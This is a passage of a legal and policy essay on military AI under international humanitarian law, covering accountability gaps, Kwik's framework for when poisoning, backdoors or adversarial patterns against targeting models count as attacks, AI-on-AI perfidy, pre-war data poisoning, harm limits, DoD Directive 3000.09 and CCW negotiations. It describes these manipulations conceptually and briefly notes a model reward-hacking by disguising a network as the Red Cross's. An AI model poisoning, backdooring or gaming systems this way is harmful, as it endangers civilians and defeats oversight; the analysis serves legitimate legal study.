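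Learned behaviour makes a developer's intent harder to prove. *Algorithmic fog of war* describes an American trader's conviction for manipulating markets with an algorithm. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned to manipulate the market by itself, a conviction would have been much less likely.

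If a developer hides that a targeting system performed poorly in snow, the commander who uses it there may have made a reasonable mistake, and the developer took no part in the attack. A reviewer who approved the weapon carelessly has probably committed no international crime either, though domestic law may allow disciplinary action or a lawsuit. The remaining basis for responsibility is the state's own duty to test and review its weapons.

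All of this depends on records. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes that each system's logs link identifiable people to every stage from data collection to use. Current practice can fall far short of that. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, reports that the US department responsible for strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 said, when pressed, that it could not determine whether AI was involved.

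### The dispute over an accountability gap

Critics argue that autonomous weapons create an **accountability gap**, in which nobody can be held responsible for wrongful civilian deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. He argued that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for choices they could not predict or control, and meaningless to punish the machine. He thought a just war requires that someone be responsible for each wrongful death, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

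Sparrow's argument does not work well for the commander on the road in summer, who knows roughly how many civilian vehicles the drones will hit, or for the one in the snow, who knows that the test results no longer apply. It is fair to blame both for their choices. The argument fits a failure that no one could have foreseen, but a guided bomb with a hidden defect can also kill civilians without anyone being to blame, and few people think that makes all guided bombs unethical.

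Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic made a more legal argument in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*, pointing out that criminal law requires a guilty mind, command responsibility is designed for human subordinates, and immunities block most lawsuits by victims. This argument is most convincing when the commander in the snow is careless rather than reckless, because civilians die through an avoidable error but no international crime has occurred. However, as Pacholska notes, the report accepted that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy. The gap it describes is mainly in punishment and compensation, and much of it already exists for human errors such as the Kunduz strike.

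Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, replied to such critics in 2013 that people remain responsible because people decide to build, program and launch these weapons. He is right about a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell trucks from buses. His position is weaker where the commander only suspects a problem, since the ICC could probably not convict, and a national prosecution would require a willing state and proof of what the commander knew. Existing law mostly treats deaths from an unforeseeable failure as accidents. This is consistent, but it means the victims' families receive only what the state chooses to pay.

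Pacholska thinks there is a gap, but attributes it to IHL's unclear treatment of mistakes rather than to AI. For future weapons that can change their own rules, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, so that responsibility would no longer depend on a commander's wrongdoing. That would settle whose act the strike was, but not whether a reasonable mistake breaches the law.

In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts" even when they were not at fault. This would help most where the other approaches fail, because the families of civilians killed by a drone in the snow would not have to prove what the commander knew. A state that had to pay for each civilian vehicle it struck would also have a reason to test its drones in winter. But Crootof defined war torts as serious violations of IHL, so her scheme would cover an unforeseeable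 failure only if striking civilians counts as a violation regardless of what the commander believed.

*Algorithmic fog of war* cites several writers who reject strict liability for militaries on legal, philosophical and economic grounds. Strict liability limited to autonomous weapons would also be hard to justify to the families in Minab, who would get nothing if the cause was an old database entry rather than an autonomous weapon. Extending it to every mistaken strike would be fairer, but states that now make voluntary payments without admitting liability would have little reason to agree.

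## Who is the attacker when the model was subverted

When an adversary deceives or tampers with a weapon, both sides contribute to the strike, because the deployer launched the weapon and the adversary changed what it hit. IHL places its strictest duties on the attacker, including the duties to verify the target and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so it matters which side counts as the attacker. The other side must still take constant care to spare civilians in its military operations (Article 57(1) of AP I) and, as far as feasible, protect civilians under its own control (Article 58), but it does not have to assess proportionality. Kwik warns that if the law leaves it unclear who the attacker is, each side can blame the other and neither will take the attacker's precautions.

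Under AP I, an attack is an act of violence "against the adversary", whether in offence or defence, and the adversary is the opponent of whoever uses the violence. A sticker or an altered training image is not violent in itself, but lawyers increasingly judge such acts by their effects. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects.

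### From seizing a weapon to deflecting it

An intruder who takes full control of an armed drone and fires its missile is the attacker. Kwik considers this case uncomplicated. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a non-binding text that an international group of experts published in 2020, anyone who "wrests control" of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as they control it. If the intruder acts for a state, that state is responsible too.

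A state that redirects a weapon is an attacker even if its motives are good. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a worked example for lawyers, a state hacks an incoming missile to save its own civilians and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood on the other side. The analysis concludes that this state has unlawfully attacked civilians, because it knew or could clearly foresee what the missile would do. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) also argues that sending a missile back towards the side that launched it is an attack.

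Most of the manipulations described in earlier sections give an adversary much less control than this. The Oslo Manual's commentary distinguishes three cases of partial control:

- The adversary knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target, or a category of targets, of its choice. The adversary is responsible for the consequences.
- The adversary intends the weapon to strike civilians or other protected people and objects, or to strike indiscriminately. The adversary is again responsible.
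- The adversary foresees that the weapon's strikes will become indiscriminate but does not intend it. The adversary has probably breached its lighter duties, but the deployer remains the attacker.

The commentary is loosely worded on the third case, and this is how Kwik reads it.

Boothby (2018), in *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies*, uses "parry" for an act that turns violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one. A defender who jams a missile so that it misses has parried it. In Boothby's view the defender does not become the attacker, because they never tried to use the missile as their own weapon. He took roughly the same view in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, August 2026), writing that mere deflection would be difficult to call an attack. But he expected many cases between deflection and full control to be hard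 to classify.

Two sides may also fight for control of a weapon until it crashes among civilians. The Oslo Manual says it might then be impossible to hold either side responsible. The Cyber Law Toolkit analysis argues that the defender bears at least some responsibility for the harm if it could predict that the struggle would put people at greater risk and went ahead anyway.

### Kwik's five strategies

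Kwik's 2024 framework sorts manipulations by what the adversary is trying to achieve, and then considers what the adversary knows about the likely violence.

| What the adversary wants | Its state of mind about the harm | Is the manipulation an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon strikes the deployer's own forces | Means to harm them, and may know or suspect that civilians will be hit too | Yes |
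| The weapon strikes civilians | Means to harm civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The weapon strikes anything except the adversary's forces | Does not care what is hit, but may know or strongly expect that something will be | Yes, if the harm is foreseeable |
| The weapon misses its targets | Expects less violence | Usually not |
| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | At most suspects that harm will follow | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

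The fourth answer depends on a dispute about what counts as damage. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, Denmark, Israel and Peru consider only physical damage relevant to whether a cyber operation is an attack. France, Germany and Japan, among others, think disabling the target can be enough. A uniform that hides soldiers from a drone does not obviously disable it, since the drone still detects everything else. Kwik thinks the answer makes little practical difference, because a weapon that fires less often rarely endangers more civilians.

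Whether a manipulation counts as an attack also depends on the method. Kwik considers poisoning less likely to count than other manipulations, because the deployer may not use the model for months, and the adversary cannot know where or how it will be used. A backdoor is the most likely to count, since the adversary decides when to show the trigger and what will happen then.

The framework is a proposal, and no treaty rule specifically addresses such manipulation. Kwik is on the team drafting a manual on international law and AI in warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027, according to the Völkerrechtsblog page *Jonathan Kwik*.

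### The turtle figurines

A hypothetical case in Kwik's 2024 Lieber Institute article is a good test of the framework. A state called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. Then a market vendor hands out turtle figurines, and the guns shoot dozens of people on their way home. After a media outcry, Alpha withdraws all its guns. Weeks later, its investigators find evidence that Alpha's opponent, Beta, printed the figurines with a pattern that makes the guns classify them as rifles.

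Beta wanted the guns to kill villagers, so in Kwik's analysis handing out the figurines was itself an attack, carried out through Alpha's guns. It violated the ban on attacking civilians in Article 51 of AP I, and the people behind it may have committed a grave breach under Article 85. It was an attack even though Beta never controlled the guns, and it would be one even if the pattern were unreliable. If each of 50 figurines had a 5 percent chance of drawing fire, independently of the others, there would be a 92 percent chance that the guns would shoot at least one person.

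If Beta instead slips the figurines into the packs of an Alpha patrol, this is still an attack, but on a lawful target. Beta has to consider who will be standing near the patrol when the guns open fire, and it must wait until the soldiers have left the market if it can.

Alternatively, Beta might only want the guns to waste ammunition, so it scatters figurines in the fields outside the town. The figurines are ordinary decoys if nobody goes there, but if Beta knows that children will pick them up and carry them home, it has launched an attack under Kwik's framework, even though it doesn't care what the guns hit. Under the Oslo Manual, Beta would be the attacker only if it intended the indiscriminate fire.

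Beta might instead have poisoned the guns' model months earlier to make it less accurate. If Beta did not know where Alpha would place the guns, the poisoning was probably not an attack. That changes if Beta made the model fail only in towns and knew that Alpha used it to protect convoys from ambush, because civilian deaths would then be easy to foresee.

Beta could also have made an honest mistake. Suppose it handed out the figurines to protect the villagers, believing that the pattern would make the guns ignore anyone carrying one. Beta neither wanted nor expected violence, so there was no attack. But if it never tested the pattern on a similar model, it may have breached its duty of constant care.

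The last variation concerns who controls the town, which Kwik's table does not cover. Suppose Beta holds the town and the weapon is an Alpha drone flying over it. The Cyber Law Toolkit reasons that harming people under one's own control is not violence "against the adversary", and so is not an attack under IHL. Beta would still violate the residents' right to life under human rights law, but the ban on attacking civilians would not apply to Beta's act. This is odd, since Beta's plan and victims are unchanged. The case is also realistic, and the toolkit's example is a commander who redirects a missile onto his own side's civilians so that he can accuse the enemy of a war crime.

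### Whether foreseeing harm is enough

Kwik disagrees with the Oslo Manual about an adversary that foresees indiscriminate strikes but does not intend them. He would treat it as the attacker, because even a careful deployer often cannot detect a designed pattern or a backdoor before it takes effect. Alpha's staff, for example, see only a toy turtle, while Beta knows what the toy will do and can still decide not to hand it out. If Beta is not the attacker, the only side that knows about the danger has no duty to weigh it.

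The difference matters most when the expected harm is serious but not extreme. Kwik accepts that the lighter duties already forbid a manipulation that will obviously send a weapon on a rampage in a crowded street. But if an adversary expects a manipulation to kill four civilians while getting a supply truck safely past the guns, those duties do not require it to weigh the deaths against that gain. An attacker must weigh them, and must stop if the gain is not worth that many lives.

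The Oslo Manual's own definition of an attack also supports Kwik's view. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the definition includes acts reasonably expected to cause death or damage. If expecting such harm makes a cyber operation an attack in general, it is hard to see why it should not do so when the harm comes through someone else's weapon.

However, Kwik's reason supports a narrower rule than the one he proposes. It applies to manipulations that the deployer cannot detect, but his test depends only on what the adversary can foresee. Boothby points out that electronic warfare in Ukraine is making incoming missiles miss. Kwik would usually treat such interference as too unpredictable to be an attack, but if a missile is above a large, densely populated town held by the enemy, the person jamming it can readily foresee that it may land on homes. That person may have only seconds to act, while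 the side that fired the missile knew about jamming and could have planned for it.

A better rule might treat the adversary as the attacker when it can foresee the harm and the deployer could not reasonably have detected or prevented the manipulation. That would cover the turtles and most backdoors, and leave responsibility for a jammed missile with the side that launched it. The rule should also count harm that the adversary ought to have foreseen, or an adversary could avoid responsibility by not testing its patterns.

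Neither version works well when nobody can predict the effects. In the Lieber Institute article, Kwik describes an intruder drone that joins a swarm and sends it false messages. The swarm's behaviour emerges from many small reactions, so neither side may be able to predict the result. Kwik concedes that this case stretches his framework.

Decision-support systems raise a different problem because a person still has to approve the strike. Suppose Beta plants false documents that lead a language model to recommend a school as a target, and Alpha's officer approves it. Kwik suggests considering whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the advice, and whether Beta could foresee that the officer would. The evidence on automation bias suggests that Beta often could. In that case both sides could bear responsibility, Beta for exploiting the officer's trust and Alpha for approving the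 target without making a check that was feasible.

### What the deployer still has to do

The deployer keeps its own duties even if the adversary is the attacker. Under Article 51(8) of AP I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians. Alpha must monitor its guns, step in when they behave dangerously and make them resistant to manipulation. Once the guns have shot the first villagers, Alpha must switch them off or put a person in charge of firing, whether or not it suspects Beta of interference.

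The main duty before deployment is to secure the weapon. The Cyber Law Toolkit suggests that the feasible precautions in Article 57 could include protecting a weapon's controls against intrusion, though no state has explicitly accepted this. The University of Birmingham's *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation* reaches a similar conclusion because a state can fulfil its duty to direct attacks at military objectives only if it can rely on its technology. Testers found unchanged factory passwords on several American weapon systems. A deployer that left one in place would have trouble arguing that it had done everything feasible.

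Kwik limits these duties to manipulations that a deployer can foresee and identify. A state that approves a model trained on unchecked images from the internet has probably breached its duties if the images turn out to be poisoned. A state that took every reasonable step to secure its data and still missed a sophisticated backdoor has a good defence. By contrast, in an example adapted from Kwik, soldiers who obeyed a radio message to fire on their own side would be blamed for falling for such an obvious trick. The limit is fair, but more manipulations will come to count as foreseeable. Adversarial patterns have been public knowledge for over a decade, so a deployer can no longer claim to be surprised that they exist, although a particular one may still surprise it.

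### Deceiving a machine about protected status

Deceiving an enemy weapon is usually lawful. Camouflage, decoys and false signals are ruses of war, which AP I permits. Article 37 prohibits **perfidy**, which means killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by inviting them to trust that the law protects someone, and then betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is the standard example.

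In Kwik's test case, soldiers wear sunglasses with a pattern that makes an autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff, whom it must not shoot. They walk up to the tank and destroy it. Lawyers disagree about whether this can be perfidy when no human was deceived.

The Tallinn Manual's experts split over a similar case, which Infosec Institute's *Jus in Cyber Bello* reproduces. Malware falsely identified as coming from a medical source gets past a computer network's checks and disrupts an enemy commander's pacemaker, causing a heart attack. The majority considered this perfidy because the malware betrayed the confidence of the computer system. The minority replied that confidence requires a human, and Price (2020) argues that they were right. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) notes that lawyers have generally understood belief and trust to require a conscious mind. Kwik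 preferred this view in 2024, arguing that a machine only executes its programming.

In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, June 2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that what matters for perfidy is whether a false signal of protection makes a system hold its fire. One of the three had previously taken the opposite view. They imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits the codes of a medical convoy. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as protected, and minutes later the convoy releases drones that kill people. If this were lawful, a military that programmed its weapons to spare ambulances would be easier to ambush than one that did not. They call this a compliance paradox, because it would punish states for building the law into their weapons.

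This is a very good reason for the law to cover such deception, but a weaker reason to think it already does, since Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. Even if Alpha's officers never see a false medical signal, it also deceives them because they rely on their software's classifications, so the two views may be closer than they seem. The case is clearer when an officer reads the classification and cancels a strike because of it.

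Even on the broader view, some deceptions fall outside Article 37. The article applies only when someone is killed, injured or captured, so it wouldn't cover the sunglasses example if the tank had no crew and nobody was hurt. The adversary must also intend to abuse legal protection, but it usually can't see what class a model has assigned. Beta may know only that soldiers who wear the sunglasses survive. If the model chooses only between "soldier" and "civilian", almost any pattern that hides a soldier will produce the label "civilian", and treating every such pattern as perfidy would outlaw much ordinary camouflage. Kwik suggests distinguishing an adversary that deliberately produces a protected label from one that wants any label except "soldier".

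AP I separately bans improper use of the red cross emblem and other recognised protective signals, even if no one is hurt. False medical codes seem to break this rule, but the sunglasses probably do not, since they show no emblem a person would recognise. Software might also learn such deception by itself. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, published in Articles of War, Kwik and Wiese warn that a program rewarded for reducing intrusions into a network could disguise the network as the Red Cross's, because law-abiding opponents would then leave it alone. This would be reward hacking, and a programmed ban on imitating known protected signals would prevent the simplest forms of it.

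An adversary could also make a surveillance system report dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of an arms depot, so that a strike appears disproportionate. This resembles using human shields, which AP I prohibits. Kwik's first instinct is that it is not shielding, because the prohibition exists to keep real civilians out of danger and none are present here. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live next to the depot, but accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either side. One argument for a ban is that a deployer deceived this way may later disbelieve its sensors when they detect real civilians. That harm is plausible, but the present rule on shields covers the presence and movement of actual people, and applying it to false detections would be a stretch.

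### Poisoning before a war

IHL mostly applies only once an armed conflict exists, but an adversary may want to poison a model years earlier. In the 2025 Lieber Institute article, Conti bases his case for doing so on American covert-action law, which requires a formal presidential decision and notice to Congress. He recommends using the principles of IHL as a guide even though they do not bind a state in peacetime. For example, planners would poison only military models and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He recognises that if a poisoned weapon killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States.

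American law can authorise American officials to carry out an operation, but it cannot make the operation lawful under international law. Corn and Jensen discuss the international law on sabotaging Chinese AI research in *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War. They know of no rule of international law that prohibits cyber sabotage as such, and they think poisoning data is unlikely to count as a use of force under the UN Charter. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether it did so would depend on the intended result.

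Corn and Jensen's conclusion is most convincing for poisoning that slows research, and less so for poisoning a model that will aim weapons. They themselves recount that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with tampered software, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. If a state can foresee that a poisoned model will one day kill people, the lack of immediate harm seems a poor reason to treat the poisoning as harmless.

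White's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) sets out the main objections to poisoning data before a conflict. Developers reuse and share data, so poison meant for a military system can end up in civilian infrastructure or humanitarian work, and it can be difficult or impossible to remove completely. IHL does not apply retroactively to acts committed before a conflict, so it does not require anyone to weigh these risks when the poisoning takes place. White proposes filling this gap with the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision under which the principles of humanity protect people in cases that no treaty covers. But he admits that the clause would not supply detailed rules and that most lawyers think it applies only in armed conflict.

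White's argument is therefore stronger as a reason for restraint than as a statement of current law. The gap is also smaller for backdoors than for other poisoning, because a state that plants a backdoor in peacetime has to act again to use it, by showing the model the trigger. If it does so during a war, IHL governs that second act, which may well be an attack under Kwik's framework. Poisoning that only degrades a model needs no second act, and neither does a backdoor whose trigger is common enough to appear by chance.

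The narrow trigger Conti proposes would reduce the harm to civilians, because a marking found only on one side's tanks is unlikely to appear in a hospital's images. But a narrow trigger does not limit who can copy the model. If the backdoor is in a public base model, companies in many countries may build on that model, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it.

Poisoning could also violate another state's sovereignty, though states disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that cyber operations can break (France's view) or only a principle behind other rules (the United Kingdom's). The Australian Army Research Centre advises treating AI-enabled cyber capabilities as tools that people use, and judging their legality mainly by the nature and extent of their effects in other states. By that standard, breaking into a laboratory and ruining its models is more likely to be unlawful than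 posting misleading photographs online for careless developers to download.

A state is responsible for its own forces and agencies, and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If poisoned data spreads to a country that has no part in the dispute, that country may also have a claim, but it has to show who poisoned the data.

### Proving intent and origin

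All of these distinctions depend on what the adversary knew and wanted, which is hard to prove. Kwik proposes inferring intent from the design of the manipulation. A backdoor that makes a gun fire at people holding a particular object is so specific that its maker almost certainly wanted that result, while a general loss of accuracy is much weaker evidence of intent.

The figurines would be unusually good evidence. Alpha could photograph them and some plain toy turtles of the same size, and run both sets through the guns' model. If the model classified most of the figurines as rifles and none of the plain turtles, the pattern would almost certainly be the cause. If the figurines did not fool other models, the designer probably had a copy of Alpha's model or a way to query it. The place where the vendor handed out the figurines would help to show whether the intended victims were civilians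 in a market or soldiers carrying the figurines in their packs.

None of this would identify Beta as the attacker. A third party could have captured one of the guns, copied its model and printed the turtles to make Beta look guilty. Alpha would need other evidence, such as the vendor's testimony, payments or intercepted messages. An adversary might also remove its patterns once they had worked, leaving only the weapon's recordings as evidence of them.

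Poisoned data is even harder to trace, since anyone might have uploaded a bad image years ago. Conti counts this as an advantage, and notes that an agent inside a foreign laboratory could make poisoning nearly impossible to attribute. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe another possible defence: a state could claim that its system learned the deception by itself. Testing that claim would probably require access to the system and knowledge of how its engineers designed it, both of which the state has good reason to withhold.

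The deployer has a motive to blame the enemy rather than admit that its own model mistook civilians for soldiers, and it is usually the only party that can examine the weapon. Outsiders should be sceptical of a deployer that reports subversion but will not release its logs. A deployer's account deserves more weight if it gave hashes of its logs to an outside body before the dispute began.

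## Limits on use and the rules being negotiated

Those who deploy a weapon cannot list every way its machine-learning component might fail, and they often cannot prove who caused a failure. But they can limit in advance how much damage the weapon could do if it fails. Governments disagree about whether a treaty should require such limits, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work out rules.

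### A limit on harm that needs no failure rate

The most harm that a group of weapons can do directly on one mission is

worst-case harm = weapons released × engagements each can make before someone intervenes × civilians exposed per engagement

Suppose a commander sends ten drones over a road. Each carries four small bombs and can drop one every 30 seconds. No bomb would hit more than three civilians. A supervisor watching the video needs 45 seconds to recognise a wrong strike and stop all the drones. By then each drone may have dropped two bombs.

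| Arrangement | Drones | Engagements each | Civilians exposed per engagement | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 |
| Supervisor who can stop all the drones | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Same supervisor, but the video is false | 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 |
| One bomb per drone, no supervisor | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| One bomb per drone, on an emptier stretch of road | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

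The formula doesn't include a failure rate, so it works even when nobody can predict the failure. If the unsupervised drones had a one in 1,000 chance of failing completely, the average harm from such failures would be 0.12 civilians per mission, but the worst case would still be 120. That worst case is more plausible than it would be with ten human pilots, because the drones share weights.

The limit also holds when an adversary causes the failure, as long as the adversary cannot change the numbers in the formula. The number of bombs carried is dependable because an intruder cannot increase it remotely. A software strike counter is less dependable, because an intruder who can edit the target list can probably edit the counter too.

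The number of civilians exposed is the weakest part of the calculation, because someone has to estimate it. A single strike can also expose a very large number of civilians, as at the school in Minab, and limiting the number of strikes then does little to reduce the harm. The formula omits indirect harm, such as an enemy's retaliation or a fire that spreads from a fuel depot.

### What each limit contains

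| Limit | Failures it contains | Failures it does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Strikes on objects whose use has changed, such as a bus that no longer carries soldiers | A tractor that the model labels a tank, or an altered target list |
| Area | Almost any error, if no civilians are inside the area | False position data, or civilians who enter the area |
| Duration | Changes in weather or traffic during a long mission, and slow intrusions | A failure in the first few minutes |
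| Number of strikes | Errors that repeat | One strike on a crowded place |
| Human approval | Errors that a person can see and has time to check | False data on the operator's own screen |
| Supervision with a stop command | Strikes after the operator notices a problem | The first strike, and every strike if the link is down |
| Self-deactivation | A weapon that has lost contact or outlasted its mission | Anything that goes wrong before it switches off |

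In August 2026 the ICRC made the strictest proposal on target types. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military objective, whereas a bus or a petrol station can become one through its use, and that use may end before the weapon arrives.

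This rule would have forbidden sending the Molniya to look for propane tanks at a petrol station, but it does not protect against a model that mistakes a tractor for a tank.

Several limits can fail together if they rely on the same instrument. An area limit and a command to switch off outside the area both depend on position data, so one false signal defeats both. A timer with its own clock would still work. An adversary can also exploit self-deactivation. If an air-defence weapon shuts down whenever it loses contact, jamming its radio will disable it. A munition that has switched itself off may still contain explosives when somebody finds it.

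### Supervisors who see the same false data

Human approval filters out errors only if the operator has information that the model lacks or interprets the same information better. Let *s* be the share of wrong targets caused by false data that the operator also sees and believes, and *m* the share of the other wrong targets that the operator misses. Then

share of wrong targets approved = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

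If *s* is 40 percent and *m* is 10 percent, the operator approves 46 percent of the wrong targets. With perfect attention, *m* would fall to zero, but the operator would still approve 40 percent. A second source that exposes half of the false data, such as a recent satellite photograph or a camera on another drone, would cut *s* to 20 percent and the share approved to 28 percent, even if the operator's attention did not improve.

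An adversary will try to push *s* towards 100 percent by choosing deceptions that fool the person as well as the model. An intruder who replaces the video feed automatically fools both. A separate feed would help against this, but extra training for operators would not.

Automation bias and lack of time also raise *m*. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*. At that rate, they engaged one target every 86 seconds, but many teams shared the work, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each target.

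### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in DoD Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last reissued in 2023. It is meant to reduce failures that could lead to **unintended engagements**, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. This definition may not cover a strike on a school that a database lists as a base, because the commander intended to hit that building.

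The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than to the lowest possible level, while still meeting mission objectives. It gives no number for what is acceptable, but it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The requirements for testing and tampering are more specific:

- Testers must check that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges in use.
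- Developers must make AI components resilient to adversarial manipulation and spoofing, and must protect hardware and software against tampering in proportion to the harm that interference could cause.
- The armed service that owns a weapon must monitor it after fielding for changes in its data, surroundings or use that could cause failures.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

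Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. For example, a drone approved for use on summer roads might need new approval before it is used in snow.

Two large groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review. The first is supervised defences that engage objects rather than people, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The second is weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude most decision-support software, including any chatbot that helps write a target report.

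All of this leaves a lot to the commander's judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A careful decision to launch could therefore be enough, even if nobody monitors the weapon afterwards.

### The update ordered in June 2026

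In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of a Bloomberg report on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so it is not publicly known whether the update is finished or what it changes.

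The Pentagon could already have revised its 2023 directive without the public knowing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the secretary of defense must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the committees need not publish the notice. The Pentagon has recently withheld similar documents from the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the newest public version of its targeting doctrine dates from 2018. For now, the 2023 directive is the best public guide to American policy.

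### What the expert group agreed in September

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, a list of points that states could turn into a treaty or something weaker.

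The elements define these weapons by what they can do. In United Nations transcripts of the final day, the chair says the purpose a system was designed for doesn't matter. A Patriot battery that can fire by itself would therefore seem to count even while its operators use manual mode. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari warns that remote sensors and analysis software might count as parts of a weapon simply because they can feed data to it. States might then have to review them under Article 36. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the group intended this. Such reviews would still be useful against subversion, because an adversary may find the remote software easier to reach than the weapon.

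Predictability was one of the main disputes. According to the ICRC, the July draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair acknowledged in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning. He tried to keep the paragraph by explaining what each concept required. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four, and that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text.

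A related ban probably survived in the adopted text. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The July draft kept this ban as paragraph 32, and on the last evening Türkiye still listed it among the paragraphs worded as obligations. The chair's summary of the adopted text also mentions a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

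The 11 guiding principles that the convention's parties endorsed in 2019 did not mention predictability, so the new elements go further on that subject. They may be weaker on tampering. Under the 2019 principles, states should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", when they develop or acquire such weapons. The December draft does not mention hacking, spoofing or tampering, and neither did the chair when he presented the adopted text. General duties to test weapons and reduce risks could still cover security, and there is no sign that states have withdrawn the older principles.

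The omission matters because a weapon can behave predictably in every test and still fail when an adversary interferes. The December draft, which the United States helped to weaken, called for testing with realistic simulations but, unlike the American directive, did not require a simulated adversary.

The same draft included most of the limits discussed above. Under it, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can deactivate itself. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission significantly, for example through real-time learning, without human intervention. These provisions were worded with "should", so even in the draft they were weaker than the bans.

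### The Review Conference and the positions of states

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible.

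Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

Russia and the United States oppose binding rules. Russia's delegate says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, that he sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye has said that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, while Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

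Opponents of new rules also argue that these weapons can spare civilians. A 2018 US white paper, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, states that automating target identification, tracking, selection and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce collateral damage. This is plausible for guidance. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, software that keeps following the truck its operator chose may stop the drone from hitting the house beside the truck.

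However, a weapon can provide that benefit without choosing its own targets. The Pentagon's directive classifies a drone that follows an operator's chosen target as semi-autonomous, and the bans the ICRC wants would largely not affect it. The argument supports letting a machine-learning model select targets only if the model makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people it replaces, and models have not done better in the few published comparisons.

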